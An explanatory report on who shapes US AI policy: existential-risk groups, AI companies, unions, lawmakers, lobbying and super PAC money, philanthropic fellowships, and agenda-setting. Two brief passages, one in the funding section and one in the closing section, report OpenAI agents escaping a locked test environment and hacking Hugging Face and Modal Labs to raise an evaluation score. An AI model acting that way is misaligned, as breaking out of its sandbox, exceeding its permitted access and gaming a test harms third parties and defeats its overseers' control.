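# How existential-risk advocates, industry and lawmakers shape AI policy debates

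## Who takes part in AI policy debates and what they want

AI policy consists of the laws, executive decisions and official standards that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. In the United States, debate about it spread from specialists to Congress and the state legislatures after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some people want government to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Others want it to keep hiring software from screening out applicants by race, to make AI companies pay for the novels and songs they use to train their models, or to hold off on new rules until someone identifies a harm that existing law doesn't cover.

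Lawmakers can take up only a few of these concerns at a time, and the most alarming warnings do not always take priority. In September 2026, while some people were warning that AI threatened human existence, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections dealt with household electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The question is who reaches lawmakers, how, and whose objections drop out before a law takes shape.

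### How a rule becomes law

Congress makes national laws, or statutes. A bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate with identical wording, and the president then signs or vetoes it. Most bills never come to a vote because the committee that receives a bill can decline to act on it, which gives committee chairs considerable power over what everyone else debates.

State lawmakers have moved first on AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association that companies fund to represent their shared interests, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State AI laws vary widely. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised use by AI, while a 2024 Colorado law required developers of high-risk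 systems to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination (Marketplace, 2025). Colorado has since replaced its law with a milder one. California's SB 53 requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. For example, an order of 2 June 2026 led the Treasury to run a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find, as Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported. But a president cannot repeal a state law this way. Executive Order 14365, which Donald Trump signed in December 2025, therefore targeted state AI laws indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible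 for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Agencies can also use existing powers in new ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend access to its newest systems, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

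Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can write the override into a statute. Courts can also infer it when a state rule conflicts with a federal one, or when federal regulation covers a field so completely that states have no room left to regulate. Lawyers call the last case field preemption, according to a guide by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Depending on the wording, a federal law may set a minimum standard that states can exceed or a maximum that they can't.

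### Lobbying and election money

Professional lobbyists of Congress and federal agencies must register and file quarterly reports showing their clients, the subjects they lobbied on and roughly how much was spent. The reports need not show which side a lobbyist took or who called whom, so that information depends on people who talk to reporters. *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) cites current and former aides who said the firm is now regularly the first outsider that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional staff call when considering moves on AI.

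Federal law limits what a donor may give a candidate, but a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it neither gives money to candidates nor coordinates with them. It must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit that may lobby and campaign without publishing its donors. Political strategists often run both kinds of group side by side. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with money from a16z and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a lead super PAC, one arm that backs Democrats, another that backs Republicans, and an affiliated 501(c)(4) called Build American AI. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks political money, argues that this structure obscures where the money came from. The network's stated aim is to elect people from either party who will support one federal policy in place of state-by-state rules, according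 to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026).

A rival network, Public First, which favours tighter regulation, appeared some months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given $40 million to the network's 501(c)(4), Public First Action, on terms that forbid using the money to influence any candidate's election.

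### The five groups and their demands

**Existential-risk organisations** worry mainly that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They want government to restrain the most capable systems before they cause harm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

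In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has also sought more conventional policies. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include more federal investment in American chip factories, in case China invades Taiwan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which works on a wider range of AI harms, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to be established in statute. According to ARI's *Our Priorities*, it also opposes preempting state AI laws until strong federal safeguards exist. A policy manager at another safety group, the Alliance for Secure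 AI, warned in Fortune (2026) that the dispute over preemption could itself sink legislation the country needs.

Not all of these organisations are well funded. Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, appealed to the public for donations in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* because his usual funders had declined and the group had thirty days left.

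**AI developers and their investors** mostly want one national standard. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI now asks for mandatory federal safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that the rules should cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories, spare startups and not become a back-door restriction on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state laws. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the blueprint behind this position involves a trade-off, because Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety.

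Anthropic sells frontier models and pays to advocate tougher rules on them. It wants government to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and have a way to slow or block dangerous models. Its first gift to Public First Action came with a list of policies that included opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) denied that these policies serve its business, since they mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, but critics still suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern. The company does not want development to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that when Amodei outlined possible legislation on 30 November 2026, he included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor, but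 rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The startup investor a16z wants regulation to target harmful uses of AI. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which it published, would have prosecutors use existing fraud, civil rights and consumer laws against people who break them with AI. Congress would take the lead in regulating how companies develop models, and states would keep their power to regulate harmful uses within their borders. Developers of base models would have to disclose a few facts, such as who built the model, when, and for what purpose, but less powerful models would be exempt. The roadmap would not give the government power to block a model's release.

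**Copyright and labour groups** want consent, payment and some say over how AI enters the workplace. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023 over the use of books in its training data. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike that year, partly over studios' use of performers' digital replicas. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, wants workers to have a say before employers introduce AI. Copyright owners and workers are often allies in these debates, but film studios have interests on both sides because they want to protect their copyrights from AI companies and also employ the actors who went on strike.

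In June 2026, unions joined the opposition to a bipartisan House draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group had a different objection, that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

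**Lawmakers and officials** usually want authority to stay with their own institution. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft that the unions opposed, and in July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill in September, after a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warning had got some lawmakers' attention. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November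 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

State officials defend state power, often across party lines. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to handle risks of national scope and states to keep their authority over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year federal override of state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

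**Critics of overreach** argue that particular AI laws cover more conduct, or cost more, than the harm they target justifies. They include the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, and two smaller policy groups, TechFreedom and the Abundance Institute. Most of them favour a light national framework that would override, or preempt, state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that at a discussion in May 2026, Jennifer Huddleston of Cato said a patchwork of state rules could disrupt innovation at a critical time, and Andy Jung of TechFreedom added that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. The Free State Foundation, a like-minded think tank, wants a federal framework without heavy-handed rules laid down in advance, a position it restated in *White House to Congress* (2026). These critics have had at least one Democratic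 ally in Colorado's governor, Jared Polis. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer, of the R Street Institute, reminded Congress that Polis had asked it to preempt laws like the one his own state had passed.

This last demand sounds much like the one a16z and CCIA make, which creates a difficulty for people who object to overreach. Their objections concern whom a law covers, what it requires, and whether an older law already deals with the harm, while a trade association speaks for its members. Because both tend to ask for preemption, a legislator can easily mistake an argument about a law's scope for an industry's complaint about its costs.

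### Alliances and quarrels across the groups

Press accounts have often divided participants in AI policy debates into two camps, one worried about extinction and the other about the harms that AI already does. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe how the March 2023 letter strengthened that impression, because researchers who study present harms protested that it drew attention to speculative ones. They think this picture is wrong because the two sides support many of the same policies, each side has internal disagreements, and many people belong to neither.

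OpenAI's officers say that the company supports New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers. But its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, which spent $8 million to defeat the law's author, Alex Bores, in a congressional primary, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Brockman gives as an individual, so his donations don't formally contradict the company's position, but a New York legislator could fairly wonder which signal to believe. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group, was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside audits in Illinois.

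The technology industry is also publicly divided over AI regulation. 404 Media reported that David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of using Democratic states to bring in regulation by the back door, after the company opposed a federal ban on state AI laws and backed SB 53. Leading the Future had launched with a position close to his, according to Fortune (2025).

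People who disagree about AI policy sometimes agree about who can preempt state laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute says that power lies with Congress. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC and has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, also says a president cannot eliminate state laws.

### Timeline

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a six-month pause.
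- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
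- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress.
- **December 2026:** Congress still has no comprehensive AI statute, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive it.

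## Philanthropic money, fellowships and think tanks

People who feared that AI could cause human extinction were paying for policy research in Washington years before ChatGPT. Much of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A donor's grant pays for a person or a report, which then reaches an office that is writing policy. Someone other than the donor makes a decision at each stage, so the donor's influence is hard to measure.

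### From a donor to a Senate office

Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own and works through a separate grant-making organisation that the couple co-founded, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. That organisation, Open Philanthropy, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

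The couple's giving draws on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. The largest share of their giving has gone to global health. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna compared AI with nuclear power. She said early accidents led the United States to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules beforehand might have prevented the accidents.

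Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 class of its Technology Policy Fellowship, to fund fellows, some of their host organisations and the costs of running the programme. The consultants who ran it then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that has run the fellowship since. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the largest, $11.8 million in 2023, about two-fifths of the total. Its real share could be higher, because the couple behind Good Ventures also keep money in donor-advised funds, and gifts from those appear under the fund's name.

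For the 2027 class, Horizon trains fellows part-time from January to March in subjects such as memo writing and how the federal government works. Fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon provides introductions, feedback on applications and interview practice, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon pays junior fellows, who may go only to think tanks, $78,000. Mid-level fellows get $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. Including stipends for benefits and training, a Senate office that hosts a mid-level fellow for a year gets about $150,000 worth of staff time free and directs the fellow's work. Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate* reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022, with another 35 in 2026.

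Some Horizon fellows worked for senators at the centre of AI legislation. In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to prepare it. In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or on biosecurity, which covers protection against dangerous pathogens. It also reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to obtain a licence before working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

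### Why offices accept the help

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) offers an account of this that does not depend on changing senators' minds. It treats lobbying as a subsidy to legislators. Earlier theories treated it either as a trade, usually campaign money for votes, or as persuasion. Neither explained why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. The trade theory also implied implausibly low prices. One careful study cited in the paper found that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 in contributions. Nor did the trade theory explain why legislators regularly seek out think tanks that have no campaign money to give and few members to mobilise.

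Hall and Deardorff note that legislators have to work to influence policy and care about more issues than they have time for. Outside groups give them information, political intelligence and labour to pursue goals they already hold. Hall and Deardorff call this help a matching grant because it is worth something only if the legislator also puts in effort.

An outside group can help a senator's office make more progress on AI without changing the senator's opinions. Suppose the staff have 100 hours a month to divide between AI and farm credit, and each hour produces one unit of progress on either. If *x* is progress on AI and *y* is progress on farm credit, the office can reach any combination where *x* + *y* = 100. If an outside group then supplies an hour of expert work on AI for every hour the staff spend on it, each staff hour on AI yields two units, and the limit becomes *x*/2 + *y* =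 100. A senator who keeps splitting staff time evenly goes from 50 units on AI to 100 and still gets 50 on farm credit.

The subsidy has also made AI easier to work on than issues with less outside help. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that because outside help is more plentiful for some causes than others, legislators drift towards the parts of their agenda that moneyed groups share. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes a summary of the argument in which the process is corrupt even though nobody takes a bribe. Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, model policymakers who deliberately induce lobbies to supply the help.

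Horizon fellows fit the theory imperfectly because they answer to their host office, while lobbyists answer to their clients. But fellows choose their office, much as lobbyists choose which legislators to help, so the result can look similar. Fellows who know about AI will tend to apply to senators already working on AI, and those senators have the most use for them.

Congress does need the labour. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports and cost $22 million a year when it closed, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff now come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. Companies fill part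 of the gap with briefings. Meta alone spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly as much as Horizon received in the three years to 2024.

Fellowships of this kind also predate the dispute about AI. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. Its founder told Roll Call that it copied its design from a health policy programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026).

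### What "well-funded" means

Whether people worried about extinction have a lot of money depends on what they want to spend it on.

Technical research on how to make AI systems safe, and how to test whether they are, receives a great deal of philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). One recipient is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Redwood runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Such grants pay for engineers and computing time, and they matter to policy mostly when officials need someone independent to tell them what a model did.

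Coefficient's total spending on AI safety is larger. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, estimates it at $400 million for 2025, based on published grants. Berger's figure comes from different accounts, so subtracting it from this estimate gives only a rough idea of what went to training, governance and everything else.

Policy research has received fewer but very large grants. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, making Open Philanthropy almost the centre's only funder. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Researchers at these organisations write reports, brief staff and testify when a committee invites them, but they don't usually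 campaign for a bill.

Advocacy, which means asking lawmakers to pass or reject something specific, has received less funding than research. This is partly because US tax law makes research much easier for private foundations to support, since they pay a penalty tax on money they earmark for lobbying. The Center for AI Policy, which did this kind of advocacy, was running out of money. *The Flood*, Leicht's essay on the money about to reach AI safety advocacy organisations, argues that Washington still has only a handful of them and that their range of tactics is narrow.

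Other donors are less cautious than Coefficient. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025 by the bulletin's estimate. His stated priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Anthropic has given Public First Action more than the fund gave in 2025, which makes a frontier developer one of the biggest funders of the push for tougher rules that these donors also favour.

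### The conflict-of-interest complaint

In response to Politico's investigation, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where the organisation funding them has policy interests, or draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress, and called that a conflict of interest.

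Stretton's description mixes two worries, one about the donors' money and one about their beliefs. The financial ties were considerable. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant that carried no ownership, and that the board member had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his investment into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle, which Tuna told Forbes India was partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. The move addresses the concern about personal enrichment,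 but a rise in Anthropic's value would still increase the money available for the couple's causes.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Politico had found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that casts some doubt on the claim about screening, because it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. But the document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, and by 2023 the line about shared interest no longer appeared on Horizon's own page.

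Even if Zwetsloot's reply is entirely true, it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a funder that chooses the subject doesn't need to choose people by their opinions. A fellowship for AI and biotechnology adds staff to those two subjects and none to, say, wage theft, whatever the fellows believe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that within AI policy the network would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI systems already cause.

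Stretton's remedy would also deprive Congress of useful help. Hall and Deardorff argue that offices value outside help because it saves staff work, such as drafting. A fellow who may not draft bills or brief members on AI isn't much use to a senator writing an AI bill. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from and who pays them, which would be easier to grant.

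### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The same money also reaches policy through RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director and then a technology official in President Biden's White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic.

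In the month of the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed members of a philanthropic network a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was not a RAND report, and that he wanted it kept off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson told Politico that the proposal wasn't final and that strict guidelines keep funders from influencing RAND's analysis. Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said the witnesses' testimony had underscored his fright about AI.

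Congress passed no licensing law, but on 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies training models with over 10²⁶ computing operations, more than anyone was known to have used at the time, to tell the Commerce Department about their training, security and safety test results. In December Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order and advanced these reporting requirements. Politico cited a researcher with knowledge of the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting.

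This episode ties particular people to a particular provision more closely than any other in this channel. Even so, it's hard to say what the order would have looked like without them. Several of the largest AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and share information about risks, so officials might well have turned those promises into a reporting rule anyway. The rule was also much weaker than the licensing Alstott had proposed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

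### Britain's taskforce

In Britain, people with similar concerns went to work directly for the government. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, later known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay in the Financial Times two months earlier calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce recruited researchers to test models and listed the Center for AI Safety among its first partners. Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million in late 2022.

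Politico's October 2023 article went further, saying in a single sentence that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it named no one. The movement and those efforts certainly shared people and ideas. That isn't the same as philanthropists paying for the result, because the money was public and ministers chose the chair.

The taskforce also outlasted the government that created it. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security risks. Transformer noted that the institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for specialists. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise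 when it could hire its own. He thinks private fellowships are good on the whole, but also a sign of how weak the present system is.

### Under a hostile administration

By September 2026, Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, called the movement's ideology dangerous. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the campaign as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

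Horizon was recruiting for the executive branch that same summer. A notice that Rutgers carried in July lists the Department of War, the White House and the Commerce Department among its past hosts, though some placements may date from the Biden years. A new Rapid Response Fellowship, with applications due on 22 July, aimed to put experienced people into executive offices as soon as possible. Agencies still have to accept the fellows, so the call for applicants shows only what Horizon hoped to do.

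Horizon has also begun working with conservatives. In 2026 it ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, and some past participants have gone on to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Harvard (2026), which advertised the event to students. Hammond thinks that Republicans are especially short of technical staff, so help from a conservative group may be welcome in offices that would refuse help they associated with effective altruism.

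Funding is growing. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving to spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, though Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Coefficient has also hired Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as its first managing director of public policy, and has advertised for staff in Washington to work on US AI policy.

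Stan reported in September that Berger expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic listed its shares in November. Only part of that money would go to AI policy, but it would leave the people who scrutinise AI companies dependent on donors whose wealth rises and falls with those companies. Leicht also worries that money flowing visibly into a few like-minded groups rouses opponents and makes politicians wary of the whole subject.

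### Placements and texts

Horizon and its funders mostly track fellows' careers. Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows have gone on to full-time work in policy and government. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by Founders Pledge, another funder, cites the share of fellows who stay in public service and how much the fellowship affected their decision to enter it. These measures are sensible for a programme that says it exists to train public servants, but they don't show whether fellows have changed the text of any bill.

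The offices' own accounts from 2023 suggest that fellows' roles varied a good deal. Young's spokesperson said his fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee then hired that person full-time. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Blumenthal's wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. All of these offices had reason to understate a fellow's influence, and fellows looking for their next job have reason to exaggerate it.

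Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests why voting records won't show whether fellows influence legislation. If outside help mainly lets legislators do more of what they already wanted, a senator with a fellow votes the same way as before, but the office has time to write bills it otherwise couldn't. To detect that effect, a researcher would need successive drafts of bills and some idea of what similar offices produced without a fellow.

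Victoria Houed, whom TechCongress placed in the House Speaker's office, told Roll Call that committee seats, seniority and leadership posts mattered more there than good ideas. She helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Lawmakers then proposed bills to restrain the large technology platforms, but Congress never passed the main ones.

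## Open letters, warnings and advertising

Fellows and think tanks mostly help an office with work it has already chosen. Open letters, public resignations and advertisements can influence lawmakers earlier, while they are still deciding which problems to work on.

### How a subject reaches the agenda

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives a standard account of this, based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three processes that run mostly independently. People come to see some condition as a problem that government should fix, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists write proposals, many of which go unused for years. Elections, new officials and shifts in public mood change what is politically possible. A new law becomes much more likely when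 a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and he used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who wait for one with a proposal ready.

Advocates often have a solution first and attach it to whichever problem comes along. Kingdon's model is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, and anyone who wants a law can claim that a policy window is opening. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026), which describes software that rates Spanish song lyrics, uses Kingdon's framework to suggest that a window may be approaching for its own rating system.

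### The extinction statement and the 2023 hearings

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 is a single 22-word sentence that names a problem but proposes no law, agency or test. That probably made it easier for people who disagreed about policy to sign. The signatories included the heads of the leading laboratories, professors in China and a former president of Estonia, but no leader from Meta. In its press release, the center cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future.

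Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified to Congress two weeks before the statement came out, so the statement can't explain why senators began holding hearings, although it may have influenced what they discussed. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 25 July was the committee's fifth on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). All three witnesses at that hearing had signed the statement: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

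The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, connected the warning to his voters. He said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. He thought the witnesses' written testimony reinforced those fears, and he mentioned human extinction.

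Blumenthal proposed independent testing, disclosure rules, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, and a new agency. Jeff Alstott of RAND had been sharing a licensing proposal with congressional staff since the spring. On the day of the hearing, the Future of Life Institute offered Congress five principles for oversight (Aguirre, 2023, *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*).

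But the senators had other concerns. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and said the true nightmare was a few corporations with the power of governments. Amy Klobuchar focused mainly on fake political advertisements. Blumenthal himself called job losses potentially one of the worst nightmares. Even Amodei mentioned extinction only in his written testimony, as a long-term risk, and spent his short opening remarks on the nearer danger that AI could help people misuse biology.

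Congress lacked a favourable political moment. Hawley complained that senators talked a great deal about restraining large technology companies but brought nothing meaningful to the floor. The main federal response was therefore President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on AI risk that November. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for extinction risk, cites the summit as an example of policy interest that needs a stronger argument behind it. That may be right, but in Kingdon's account officials only have to recognise a problem, which they can do whether or not the case for it is sound.

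### July to September 2026

In 2026 the warnings followed an incident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Kingdon called such incidents focusing events because they draw attention to a problem that statistics and arguments had left abstract.

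Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days later. They had already published draft legislation in June, so the break-in can't have prompted the bill, though it gave them a vivid argument for it.

On 28 July employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE reported 1,134 signatures that day (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

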